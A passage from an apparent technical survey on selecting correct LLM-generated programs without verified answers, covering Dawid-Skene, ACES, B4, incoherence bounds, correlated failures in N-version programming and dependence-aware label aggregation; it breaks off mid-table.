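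For the Dawid-Skene version, each program's answers become a row of ones and zeros that show whether it agreed with the most common answer. A, B and C have 1, 1, 0. D and E have 0, 1, 1, and F and G have 1, 0, 1. The model has to divide the inputs into those where the most common answer is right and those where it is wrong. We can compare the three ways of separating one input from the other two:

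- If the third input is separate, A, B and C fit perfectly. Each of the other four programs has one 1 and one 0 on the first two inputs. The best the model can do is give each of those answers a probability of 1/2, so each program contributes a factor of 1/4. The total is (1/4)⁴ = 1/256.
- If the first input is separate, D and E fit perfectly and the other five programs each contribute 1/4, for a total of 1/1,024.
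- If the second input is separate, F and G fit perfectly and the total is again 1/1,024.

The factor for prevalence is the same in all three cases, so the likelihood favours the division that fits A, B and C by four to one.

EM finds this division starting from the vote shares, which give the most common answers to the three inputs probabilities of 5/7, 5/7 and 4/7 of being right. After one iteration the probabilities are 0.83, 0.83 and 0.28, so the majority answer to the third input is already more likely wrong than right. At convergence A, B and C have a reliability score of 1 and the others have 1/3, which equal the shares of the three inputs that each program gets right. ExeCRE would adopt one of the correct programs.

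Removing C leaves the most common answers the same, because each now has four programs for it and two against. But the data now treat the three pairs equally, since each pair disagrees with the majority once, D and E on the first input, F and G on the second, and A and B on the third. Each division now fits one pair perfectly and leaves four programs contributing 1/4 each, so all three divisions have a likelihood factor of 1/256 and the data no longer favour A and B.

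If EM starts from the vote shares, it can't move, because all three majorities have the same share of 4/6. Every program gets a score of 5/9 and ExeCRE falls back, which is safe. But the likelihood can favour the wrong programs. Suppose we add a fourth input, with a subtotal of 25 and six items, on which the same bug makes D and E wrong again. The likelihood now favours treating D and E as the reliable programs by almost five to one, because separating the two inputs on which they disagree with the other programs explains more of the table.

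So the correction in the original example came from having three correct programs against two with each bug. For the Dawid-Skene model to make that correction, the correct programs had to outnumber each group that made the same mistake, but they didn't have to be a majority.

### ACES

In ACES, Sun and colleagues use the pass matrix to score tests instead of programs. They start from the idea that an imperfect test can still be useful, while a correct test that every solution passes doesn't help separate good solutions from bad ones. A test's value for ranking depends on its discriminative power, d.

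Calculating d directly requires knowing which solutions are correct. ACES instead checks whether each test agrees with the others. It holds out one test and ranks the solutions by how many of the remaining tests they pass. Then, across all pairs in which one solution passes the held-out test and the other fails it, ACES calculates how often the passing solution ranks higher, counting a tie as half. The result is the test's leave-one-out AUC, where AUC is a standard measure of how well a ranking separates two groups. A value above 0.5 means the test agrees with the others, and a value below 0.5 means it contradicts them.

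Sun and colleagues prove an identity that connects this observable number to d. For test j it is

E[leave-one-out AUC] − 1/2 = π(1 − π) / (pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)) × (A − 1/2) × dⱼ.

Here π is the share of solutions that are correct, pⱼ is the share of all solutions that pass test j, and A is the probability that the other tests rank a random correct solution above a random incorrect one.

The proof considers a solution that passes the test and one that fails it. If the first is correct and the second is not, the other tests rank the first higher with probability A. If it's the other way round, the probability is 1 − A. If both are correct or both are incorrect, it is 1/2. The overall probability therefore exceeds 1/2 by (A − 1/2) times the difference between the probabilities of the first and second cases. By Bayes' rule, this difference is π(1 − π)dⱼ / (pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)).

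Suppose 30% of solutions are correct, and a test passes 80% of the correct solutions and 40% of the incorrect ones. Its d is 0.4 and its overall pass rate is 0.52. If A is 0.8, the expected AUC is 0.5 + (0.21/0.2496) × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.60. A misleading test that passes 40% of correct solutions and 80% of incorrect ones has an expected AUC of 0.38. ACES would give weight to the first test and none to the second.

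But if the other tests usually rank incorrect solutions higher, so that A is 0.2, the two AUCs become 0.40 and 0.62. ACES would then keep the misleading test and reject the good one. This is another form of label swapping, and it needs the same kind of remedy. Sun and colleagues assume that the average discriminative power of the M tests exceeds 2√(ln 2 / M), which is about 0.07 for 500 tests and 0.17 for 100. Individual tests can be arbitrarily misleading as long as the average meets this condition.

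The identity also assumes conditional independence. Sun and colleagues justify this by saying the solutions and tests are independent samples from the language model. Independent sampling makes one solution independent of another, but one solution's results on different tests can still be related, as in the earlier example of the empty list.

ACES comes in two versions. ACES-C starts from equal weights, multiplies each test's excess AUC by pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) to remove the effect of its pass rate, and sets negative results to zero. The resulting weights are approximately proportional to d for the useful tests. ACES-O keeps adjusting the weights to increase their overall agreement, so that a better ranking can improve the scores of tests that looked bad at first. ACES-C takes about 9 milliseconds per problem and ACES-O a little under a second.

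### Results for ACES

In the main experiment, GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model several generations old, wrote all the solutions and tests. HumanEval+ has the same problems as HumanEval but stricter tests for the final check. The table shows the percentage of problems whose top-ranked solution was correct.

| Problems | Random choice | Voting | CodeT | ACES-C | ACES-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 68.4 | 80.5 | 78.1 | 82.9 | 84.2 |
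| HumanEval+ | 58.8 | 69.5 | 67.9 | 71.3 | 74.4 |
| MBPP | 66.8 | 68.6 | 71.9 | 71.2 | 72.4 |

The improvement from 80.5% to 84.2% on HumanEval amounts to six more problems out of 164. Sun and colleagues report that changing ACES-O's settings within a reasonable range can move the results by up to two points, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain, but there was a gain on all three sets of problems.

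Most of ACES-C's advantage comes from giving better tests more weight. When Sun and colleagues removed the tests with an AUC of 0.5 or below but weighted the rest equally, accuracy on HumanEval was 81.1%, compared with 82.9% for the full method. Weighting also reduced the number of tests needed, since ACES-C did better with 100 tests than voting did with all 500.

These methods can work on such problems because, when a correct and an incorrect solution get different results on a test, the correct one is usually the one that passes. Sun and colleagues compared every correct solution with every incorrect one on every test that did not give all solutions the same result. On HumanEval, only the correct solution passed in 22.6% of these comparisons, and only the incorrect one passed in 5.3%. In the rest, both passed or both failed. On MBPP the figures were 30.7% and 10.2%, a smaller relative advantage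 for the correct solution.

The appendix repeats the experiment with three newer but still fairly small models. On HumanEval, the better version of ACES beat voting by 1.2 to 2.4 points. The differences were larger and less consistent on LeetCodeDataset, a harder collection of problems:

| Language model | Random choice | Voting | ACES-C | ACES-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 14.6 | 14.0 | 17.5 | 15.4 |
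| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 20.5 | 23.3 | 28.1 | 21.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B | 20.7 | 17.1 | 25.0 | 19.7 |

For two of the three models, voting was worse than choosing a solution at random. ACES-C was better than both in every case. ACES-O did best in the main experiment, but here it was worse than voting for one of the models and worse than random choice for another. Someone without verified answers would not know which version to use.

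### Problems where the average test is misleading

Sun and colleagues used verified answers to check how often their assumption holds, looking only at problems with both correct and incorrect solutions. The average discriminative power was high enough to meet the assumption on 83% of these problems in HumanEval and 71% in MBPP.

The 239 MBPP problems were also divided into three groups by average discriminative power. In the easiest group, every method solved at least 97% of the problems, so there was little left to gain. Most of the improvement came from the middle group of 89 problems, of which voting solved 35, ACES-C 46 and ACES-O 52. In the hardest group of 14 problems, no method solved more than one.

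Across the three groups, 52 problems had an average discriminative power of zero or below. ACES-O solved 16 of them and ACES-C solved nine. Both did better than voting, so ACES can still help when its assumption fails. But both variants chose a wrong solution for more than two thirds of these problems, even though each had at least one correct solution available. We can't identify these problems from the pass matrix, because average discriminative power depends on which solutions are correct.

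ACES is also better at recognizing useful tests than misleading ones. It gave a positive weight to at least 94.8% of the tests with positive discriminative power. On MBPP, 26.3% of the tests were misleading, and ACES-C still gave a positive weight to about two thirds of them (17.3% of all tests). Most of these had discriminative power close to zero and did little harm.

ACES-O's repeated adjustment can't solve the underlying problem, because misleading tests can agree with each other too. Sun and colleagues constructed a difficult example with eight solutions and ten tests, four of them strongly misleading. Voting ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one 60% of the time, ACES-C 77% and ACES-O 100%. But the quantity that ACES-O is designed to maximize would be just as high, at its upper limit of 0.5, if almost all the weight went to the most misleading test and the rest to the other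 three misleading tests. Every incorrect solution would then rank above every correct one. ACES-O avoided that outcome because it started from the ordinary vote, which was slightly better than chance.

### Ranking solutions and estimating accuracy

The results for ACES show that agreement can help rank the solutions to one problem, but not that it can measure how likely the chosen solution is to be correct. In ACES-C, the expected weight of a useful test is its discriminative power multiplied by π(1 − π)(A − 1/2), where π is the share of correct solutions and A measures how well the tests rank the solutions. This factor is unknown, but it is nearly the same for every test in a problem, so it has almost no effect on the ranking. Recovering a test's discriminative power, however, would require knowing the factor.

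ExeCRE has to rank programs and also decide whether the best one is good enough to adopt, and its results show that the reliability score helps with that decision. The score estimates the share of inputs on which a program is right, so a score of 0.95 does not mean a 95% chance that the program is correct. With the threshold at 0.95, 86.5% of the adopted programs were correct in the DeepSeek experiment. The same threshold gave 94.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that two smaller models solved by writing code. What a given score implies about correctness therefore depends on the problems and the language model.

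Ravuri and Amarasinghe use a simpler score, the share of programs that fall in the largest group with identical outputs. They generated 100 programs for each LiveCodeBench problem, half with GPT-4o and half with Claude 3 Haiku. On 212 problems with a single right output for each input, a program from the largest group was correct 51% of the time, compared with 35% for a program chosen at random.

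The size of the largest group also helped decide when to answer. Answering only when that group was big enough reduced the error rate from about 65% to 2%, but only 36.8% of the problems were then answered. There were no errors when the group contained more than 57% of the programs, so a group share of 0.6 went with an observed accuracy of 100%, not 60%. The share was useful for ranking problems by how safe they were to answer, but it wasn't an estimate of accuracy. Finding the right thresholds also required the correct answers.

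On HumanEval, four wrong programs came from groups large enough to pass the threshold. Each time, the language model had misunderstood the problem. It solved all four problems after Ravuri and Amarasinghe added a clarifying sentence to each description.

Valentin and colleagues provide the clearest comparison between ranking and accuracy. They define *incoherence* as the probability that two programs from the same language model give different outputs for a random input. Whenever that happens, at least one program is wrong. If each program is wrong with probability E, the probability that at least one of two is wrong can't exceed 2E. Therefore

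incoherence ≤ 2E, or E ≥ incoherence / 2.

This guarantee holds even if the annotators' errors are not independent and the annotators do no better than chance. Disagreement proves that there are errors, but annotators can also agree on a wrong answer.

Researchers measured incoherence for 16 language models, using ten programs per problem and 1,000 inputs. Ranking the models by the share of problems with any disagreement gave almost the same order as ranking them by the share with any error. The rank correlation was 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval, where 1 means identical rankings. Disagreement was therefore nearly as good as verified answers for ranking these models by how well they write code.

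Incoherence was much worse at estimating accuracy than at ranking models. The average incoherence on MBPP was 0.12, which guarantees an error rate of at least 0.06, but the actual error rate was 0.30. On problems where the programs showed no disagreement, the error rate was still 19% on MBPP and 5% on HumanEval. The rankings could still be accurate because they only require that models with more errors also produce programs that disagree on more problems. Errors hidden by agreement don't affect the rankings if every model has a similar amount of them.

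Turning an agreement score into an error rate therefore requires some verified answers. *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2026) scores the chosen program by the share of programs that behave like it. It sets the threshold on problems with known answers, so that the risk of accepting a wrong program stays below a chosen limit. A threshold set on MBPP kept the risk below the limit in most trials on HumanEval, which suggests that the verified answers do not always have to come from the same set of problems. But both sets contain short Python exercises, so this is a fairly easy test of whether a threshold carries over.

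## The case that shared mistakes defeat it

The Dawid-Skene model has no parameter for shared mistakes, so any agreement they cause raises the estimated accuracies. The argument against applying the model to a coder and a tester is that these inflated estimates can rank bad annotators above good ones even when the model fits the data perfectly.

### Two annotators who make the same mistakes

Suppose doctor A reads 90% of X-rays correctly, and doctors B and C each read 70% correctly. Each doctor is equally accurate on both classes. A works independently, but C always copies B's answer.

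A and B agree on 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of X-rays. A and C also agree on 66%, and B and C agree on all of them. The values of 2q − 1 are therefore 0.32, 0.32 and 1, and the three-annotator formula gives

d_A² = 0.32 × 0.32 / 1 = 0.1024, and d_B² = d_C² = 0.32 × 1 / 0.32 = 1.

This makes d_A 0.32, so the estimated accuracies are 0.66 for A and 1.0 for B and C. The best doctor, A, therefore gets the lowest estimate.

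Multiplying the estimated d values in pairs gives 0.32, 0.32 and 1 again, so the estimates fit the agreement rates exactly. They also fit the share of X-rays with each combination of answers, because this solution takes B's answer as the true label and A's estimated accuracy is the rate at which A agrees with B. A goodness-of-fit test would not detect the error, and more X-rays would only make the wrong estimates more precise. Labels based on these estimates are right 70% of the time, although A alone is right 90%.

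C does not have to copy every answer. If C copies B on two thirds of the X-rays and reads the rest independently, they agree on 86% of them, compared with 58% if they never shared an answer. The estimates are still badly wrong:

| Share of X-rays on which C copies B | B and C agree | Estimated accuracy of A | Estimated accuracy of B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58% | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 19% | 66% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
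| 67% | 86% | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.66 | 1.00 |

Copying on about a fifth of the X-rays is enough to hide A's advantage, and any more makes A look like the worst of the three.

A fourth doctor, D, who works independently would expose the problem. If D is right 80% of the time, applying the formula to A, B and D gives the correct accuracy of 0.9 for A, which contradicts the estimate from A, B and C. But this check needs an annotator who doesn't share the mistake, and another program or test from the same language model may well share it.

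### A shared misreading in the pass matrix

Suppose a problem asks for a function that removes from a list every number that occurs more than once. For the list 1, 2, 2, 3 the correct output is 1, 3. A language model could easily misread this as keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3.

The model writes ten solutions and ten tests. Six solutions and six tests follow the misreading, and the other four of each follow the specification. Every test uses a list with a repeated number, so each group of solutions passes only its own group's tests:

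| | 6 tests that follow the misreading | 4 correct tests |
|---|---|---|
| 6 solutions that follow the misreading | all pass | all fail |
| 4 correct solutions | all fail | all pass |

The misreading has a CodeT score of 6 × 6 = 36 and the correct group has 4 × 4 = 16, so CodeT selects the misreading. MaxPass also selects it, because its solutions pass six tests and the correct ones pass four.

The score that Chen and colleagues derived for B4 leads to the same choice. With α and β₀ both at 10, the scores are:

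| Group taken as correct | B4 score | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The misreading | B(1, 25) × B(17, 10) × B(16, 5)² | 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| The correct solutions | B(1, 25) × B(37, 10) × B(14, 7)² | 3.33 × 10⁻²⁴ |

B4 therefore favours the misreading by about 37,600 to one. A factor of 49 arises because the prior gives larger groups more weight. The remaining factor of about 767 comes from the prior on θ₀, the probability that an incorrect solution passes a wrong test. Incorrect solutions have passed wrong tests 36 times out of 36 if the misreading is wrong, but only 16 times out of 16 if the smaller group is wrong.

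B4 can represent the true situation, in which θ₀ is 1 for this problem, but its prior makes such a value almost impossible. The larger settings of α and β₀ that Chen and colleagues use on real problems would increase the odds in favour of the misreading. Flat priors, with both settings at 1, would reduce those odds to about 2.2 to one.

ACES fails as well. When it holds out a test that follows the misreading, the remaining tests rank every solution that passes that test above every solution that fails it, so the test gets a perfect AUC of 1. Each correct test gets an AUC of 0, and ACES discards it.

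No selector could solve this problem using the pass matrix alone, because the matrix would be the same if the six solutions and six tests were correct and the other four of each followed the misreading. Any rule that picks the right group in one case picks the wrong group in the other. Choosing the larger group assumes that the language model understands a problem more often than it misreads it. That may work well across many problems, but the matrix does not show which problems it fails on.

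If all ten solutions and all ten tests follow the misreading, every solution passes every test and the matrix contains only ones, just as it would if everything were correct. B4 assumes that at least one solution is correct, and all the solutions have the same row, so it accepts them all with a probability of 100%.

### When more tests make the choice worse

A shared misreading can mislead a vote without accounting for a majority of the tests. Suppose 60% of the tests are correct, and incorrect solutions pass 40% of correct tests (θ₁ = 0.4) and 10% of wrong ones (θ₀ = 0.1). A correct solution passes 60% of all tests, while an incorrect one passes 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 28%. The difference, 0.32, is the average discriminative power. With 30 tests, a correct solution has a better than 99% chance of beating a given incorrect one.

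Now suppose the wrong tests and the incorrect solutions mostly come from one misreading, which raises θ₀ to 0.95. An incorrect solution then passes 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 62% of tests, slightly more than a correct one. The average discriminative power falls to −0.02, and Wang and colleagues prove that it must be above zero for counting passed tests to work. A correct solution loses to a given incorrect one about 57% of the time with 100 tests, 76% with 1,000, and 99% with 10,000.

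The worse the tests are, the less sharing it takes to reverse the vote. When θ₁ is 0.4, θ₀ has to exceed 0.9 if 60% of the tests are correct, but only 0.4 if 40% are correct. If 80% are correct, no value of θ₀ can reverse the vote. Shared mistakes are therefore most likely to reverse the vote on problems where the language model writes poor tests, which are likely to be the harder ones.

A wrong solution can also win when the average looks good, as in the earlier four-solution example. Suppose a third of the incorrect solutions follow the misreading and pass 95% of the wrong tests, while the other incorrect solutions pass 10% of them. The average θ₀ is about 0.38, and the average discriminative power is a seemingly adequate 0.21. But the solutions that follow the misreading pass 62% of the tests and outscore the correct ones in the long run.

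### Why separate programmers fail on the same inputs

Engineers studied shared mistakes in software long before language models could write it. In the late 1970s, researchers proposed *N-version programming*, in which several people or teams write the same program separately. A computer runs all the versions and uses the output that most of them give. If each version fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, at least two of three versions fail on about three inputs in a million. Some supporters also suggested testing the versions by running them on many inputs and assuming the output is correct whenever they agree.

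Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that independent work is not enough to produce independent failures. They imagine choosing versions at random from everything that a population of programmers might write. Let h(x) be the share of those versions that fail on input x. Two randomly chosen versions both fail on x with probability h(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

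P(both fail) = mean of h² = (mean of h)² + variance of h.

If failures were independent, the probability that both fail on the same input would be only the square of the mean failure probability. This holds only if the failure probability has zero variance across inputs, meaning every input is equally hard. When some inputs are harder than others, failures coincide more often than independence predicts, even if nobody copies anyone else or misreads the specification.

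Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins that land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% of the time under another. If the conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 26% of the time instead of 25%.

The effect is much larger for reliable software, because most inputs cause no failures and a few cause many. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, 98.98% of inputs cause no failures in any version, and 10% of versions fail on the hardest inputs. The average version fails on about two inputs in 10,000. Two random versions fail together about 145 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A majority vote needs 17 versions to get its failure rate below one in a billion, whereas the independence formula gives only five. They had to invent these distributions because nobody had measured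 real ones.

Voting still helps in that example because no input makes more than half of the versions fail. On an input where 60% of the versions fail, a majority vote of three versions fails 65% of the time, and a majority vote of 21 fails about 83% of the time.

The pneumonia cases discussed earlier, which every doctor finds hard, are an example of the same effect. Adding item difficulty to the Dawid-Skene model, as GLAD does, can account for some of it. But in GLAD, a competent annotator is reduced at worst to guessing, even on the hardest item. The model therefore cannot represent items that most competent annotators get wrong, which are the items where a majority vote gives the wrong answer.

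### The Knight-Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson reported the best-known test of independence in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, separately wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program reads radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. It also reports its intermediate results, for a total of 241 true-or-false values.

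Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared their results with a carefully checked reference program's. Any wrong value counted as a failure. The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average version failed on about 700 inputs.

At least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs. The difference is about 100 standard deviations. Eight versions failed at once on two of the inputs.

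Versions from the two universities shared mistakes. One version from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a version from Irvine failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, they would probably never have coincided.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more versions. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This is valid in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds the numbers. Others checked whether three points lie on a straight line but forgot one of the two ways the points can be arranged. Knight and Leveson attribute these faults to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry. They do not think the specification was at fault, because they had rewritten it after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities.

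Supporters of N-version programming objected, especially Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students. They argued that the student programmers' development process was too casual and that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own six-version study, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

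Knight and Leveson answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after the results first appeared. They said their versions failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also pointed out that the six-version study had counted identical faults without testing whether failures were independent. Counting identical faults is not enough, because faults that look unrelated can still make programs fail on the same inputs. By then, a NASA group that included one of the critics had tested 20 other versions and also rejected the hypothesis that failures were independent.

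Testing may increase the proportion of mistakes that several versions share. After the six versions in the UCLA study had passed their acceptance tests, further testing found five more faults, two of which were identical. Five faults are too few to prove much, but Knight and Leveson suggest a plausible reason. If programmers tend to make a certain mistake, the people who write the tests are likely to make it too. The tests then remove the unusual faults and leave the common ones. This argument is stronger when one language model writes both the programs and the tests.

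A critic argued that versions that fail on the same input mislead a vote only if their wrong outputs are similar. Knight and Leveson replied that a system also fails if its versions produce no majority, which is true of a missile launcher. The critic's objection matters more for agreement-based inference than it did in the original dispute, because a selector for programs can decline to answer when the outputs are scattered. The selector goes wrong when many programs give the same wrong output, and the count of 1,255 joint failures does not show how often that happened. The risk is high with true-or-false values, because two versions that get the same value wrong must give the same wrong answer.

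The experiment also shows that voting can work well without independence. Voting among three versions reduced the average failure rate from about 700 inputs per million to about 40, though it would have fallen to about one if the versions had failed independently. No more than eight of the 27 versions failed on the same input, so a majority vote among all 27 would have been right on every one of the million inputs.

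Those versions, however, had already passed 200 tests with verified answers, a check that a coder and tester without such answers cannot run. The dependence also remains when language models replace students. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, and *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve language models. Both found far more joint failures than independence predicts.

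### What agreement shows without independence

Disagreement is still useful when mistakes are shared. Valentin and colleagues prove that error is at least half the incoherence, and this bound does not require failures to be independent.

Agreement sets no matching upper limit on the error rate. Suppose every program gives either the right output for an input or the same wrong one, and E is the share that give the wrong one. Two random programs then disagree with probability 2E(1 − E), which is 18% whether E is 10% or 90%. The lower bound of 9% is correct in both cases but does not distinguish them. If every program is wrong in the same way, the incoherence is zero and the error rate is 100%.

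An upper limit requires an assumption about which output is most common. Let c be the share of programs that give the most common output for an input. Whatever output one program gives, at most a share c of the programs match it, so two random programs agree with probability at most c. If the most common output is right, then c is 1 − E. The probability of agreement is 1 minus the incoherence, so

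incoherence / 2 ≤ E ≤ incoherence.

This holds even if the programs don't fail independently, as long as the right output is more common than any single wrong one. The 27 versions in the Knight-Leveson experiment met this condition on all one million inputs, because at least 19 were right each time.

Language models have not met this condition as reliably. On MBPP, Valentin and colleagues measured an average error rate of 0.30 and an average incoherence of 0.12. If the right output had been the most common one on every input, the error rate could not have exceeded the incoherence. Some other output must therefore have been more common than the right one on at least 0.30 − 0.12 = 18% of inputs, even if every program was wrong on those inputs. The same calculation gives at least 5% for HumanEval.

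Some of these cases may come from flaws in the problems. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that a description may be ambiguous or a reference solution wrong, so some of the programs may share a reasonable interpretation that the problem's writer did not intend. A selector would still choose a program that fails the official tests.

The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones make fewer mistakes on such short problems. But a lower error rate does not by itself make the remaining errors easier to detect. If a newer model still misreads a few problems the same way every time, its programs will agree on nearly every problem, including the ones it gets wrong.

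Generating more varied programs can reveal some shared mistakes. Averaged over the 16 models, ten programs per problem showed some disagreement on 69% of the MBPP problems with errors and 66% of those in HumanEval. For GPT-4o on MBPP, Valentin and colleagues raised this share from 72% to 81% by generating 50 programs instead of ten. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes the model's choices more random, from 0.2 to 1 had a larger effect, increasing the share from 54% to 81%. Using 10,000 inputs instead of 100 raised it only from 68% to 74%. When every program makes the same mistake on every input, only adding a program without that mistake can reveal it.

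*Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) reports a more hopeful finding about the 27 student versions. Comparing outputs can never reveal a fault that makes all the versions fail identically, but faults with identical failure behaviour were very rare. More often, two faults produced the same wrong output on some inputs and caused separate failures on others, so enough inputs could still expose both. Programs that correctly implement the same misreading of the specification, however, give the same wrong output wherever the misreading matters and the right output everywhere else, so comparing them on more inputs cannot expose it.

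## The case for adding labels or modelling the dependence

Researchers have tried to fix the Dawid-Skene model by modelling the mistakes that annotators share, verifying a few of the labels, or looking for annotators with less in common.

### Finding groups that err together

Jaffe and colleagues add a layer between the true label and the annotators. Each annotator belongs to a group with a hidden source, such as a teacher who trained several doctors. The source gives a right or wrong answer for each item, and the group's members repeat it with occasional errors of their own. The sources err independently of one another, so annotators in different groups are conditionally independent given the true label, but those in the same group share their source's mistakes.

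The method finds the groups from the annotators' agreements. In the earlier example, doctors A, B and D are right on 90%, 70% and 80% of X-rays, and C copies B. There are three ways to divide the four doctors into two pairs. If all four erred independently, multiplying the two pairs' values of 2q − 1 would give d_A × d_B × d_C × d_D in all three cases.

| Pairs | 2q − 1 for the first pair | 2q − 1 for the second pair | Product |
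|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, C and D | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.0768 |
| A and C, B and D | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.0768 |
| A and D, B and C | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.4800 |

The last product is too large, which means that at least one of its two pairs shares mistakes. With many annotators, the method works as follows:

1. For each pair, add up the differences between such products over every choice of two other annotators, using covariances. A high total suggests that the pair shares a source.
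2. Cluster the annotators by these totals. Try each possible number of groups and keep the grouping that best reproduces the covariances.
3. Apply the independent model within each group to estimate the source's answers.
4. Apply it again across the groups, with the sources as the annotators.

Jaffe and colleagues tested this on three datasets from the DNA contest for which the organizers had released the correct answers. The table gives the average of the miss rate and the false alarm rate, in percent.

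| Dataset | Best single classifier | Majority vote | Independent model | Model with groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| S2 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| S3 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

They also gave the independent model the true accuracy of every classifier, and its errors stayed the same to the nearest tenth of a point. Its weakness was therefore that it counted the same evidence several times, not that it estimated accuracy poorly. *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches* (2026) describes the same three-layer model as a way to combine classifiers in particle physics.

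In simulations with 20 classifiers, the method was close to optimal when up to six of them shared a source. It did worse with larger groups because it often failed to identify them.

Even a correct grouping can leave the accuracies undetermined. The table of products fits the true situation, in which B and C share mistakes. It fits equally well if B and C are always right, A is right 66% of the time, D is right 62% of the time, and A and D share mistakes. Both explanations give every combination of answers the same probability. Adding a fifth independent doctor would not help, because the second explanation could put that doctor in the same group as A and D. This kind of alternative explanation can be ruled out if at least three groups each have their own shared source, but solutions and tests from one language model may all depend on one reading of the problem. The method then recovers that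 reading, whether or not it is correct.

### Interaction terms for language-model judges

Balasubramanian and colleagues consider separate groups a poor description of language models that grade answers. One such judge may share training data with a second and a prompt with a third, so the dependencies overlap. They use an *Ising model*, which has a term for every pair of judges. If Jⱼ is 1 when judge j votes for class 1 and 0 otherwise, then for each true class

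P(votes | true class) ∝ exp( ∑ⱼ hⱼJⱼ + ∑ⱼ﹤ₖ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ ).

The hⱼ describe how readily each judge votes for class 1, and the *interaction terms* Wⱼₖ describe how each pair of judges votes together. A Wⱼₖ of 0.69, for example, doubles the relative probability of every pattern in which judges j and k both vote for class 1. If every Wⱼₖ is zero, the model reduces to Dawid-Skene.

If the interactions between judges differ between the classes, the log-odds of class 1 contain a weight for each judge who votes for it and an adjustment for each pair who both do. If two judges often raise the same false alarm, the adjustment is negative and their agreement counts for less. If the interactions are the same in both classes, the adjustments cancel and the best rule is again a weighted vote, though fitting the model can still improve the weights.

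The paper gives an example with three judges in which ignoring their interactions reverses the answer for one pattern of votes. A rule that assumes the judges are independent gives class 1 a probability of 97%, but the correct probability is 4%. The rule uses every judge's exact error rates, so the error comes only from assuming independence. However, that pattern occurs on just one item in 400. Over all eight patterns, the independent rule is wrong on 16.2% of items and the best possible rule on 13.8%.

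Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that the loss can persist no matter how many judges there are, even if each one is better than chance. Suppose the two classes are equally common. When the truth is class 0, about 70% of the judges vote for class 0. When the truth is class 1, 90% usually vote for class 1, but on one item in five a shared mistake makes 90% vote for class 0.

The independent rule treats a 90% vote for class 0 as overwhelming evidence for class 0, so it is wrong on 10% of all items. With enough judges, a rule that models the dependence makes almost no mistakes. Items in class 0 produce a vote of about 70% for class 0, so this rule assigns an item with a 90% vote to class 1.

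The proof assumes that the rule already has the correct parameters. Votes without labels would reveal three kinds of item, but we would need an assumption about the form of the shared mistakes to decide that the items with 90% of votes for class 0 belong to class 1. The paper says its theory does not yet cover the approximate version of EM that estimates the parameters in practice.

The experiments used six AI judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, from four developers. The judges decided whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic, and whether a summary was correct. All the models for combining the judges' votes learned from those votes without labels. The table shows the percentage of items each method classified correctly, averaged over 20 trials.

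| Task | Majority vote | Independent model | Same interactions in both classes | Different interactions in each class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80 | 82 | 88 | 90 |
| Toxicity | 69 | 72 | 77 | 79 |
| Summaries | 60 | 61 | 64 | 68 |

These gains are substantial, but each task had only six judges, who labelled between 1,000 and 3,000 training items. For six judges, the full model has 43 parameters and the independent model has 13. A pass matrix with 500 tests has 124,750 pairs of tests, so the full model would need about 250,000 interaction terms, estimated from perhaps 200 solutions. A model for code would therefore have to assume a much simpler pattern of dependence. Jaffe and colleagues mention that an earlier model with interactions between every pair of classifiers did not improve predictions.

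### Different models that fit the same data

Medical statisticians have long relaxed the independence assumption, but Albert and Dodd (2004) showed in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* that choosing the wrong form of dependence can bias the estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. When there are only a few diagnostic tests, measures of fit may not be enough to identify the right form.

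Erosheva and Joutard's *Estimating Diagnostic Error without a Gold Standard* analyses data from 4,583 women who each took six tests for chlamydia. One model gives each patient a hidden quantity, such as the severity of the infection, that affects all six results. Another assumes that some patients are so clearly healthy or infected that every test classifies them correctly. The table compares these with the independent model. Lower values mean a better fit, and the last column is the estimated sensitivity of one test, Syva-DFA.

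| Model | Pearson measure of misfit | Likelihood-ratio measure of misfit | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
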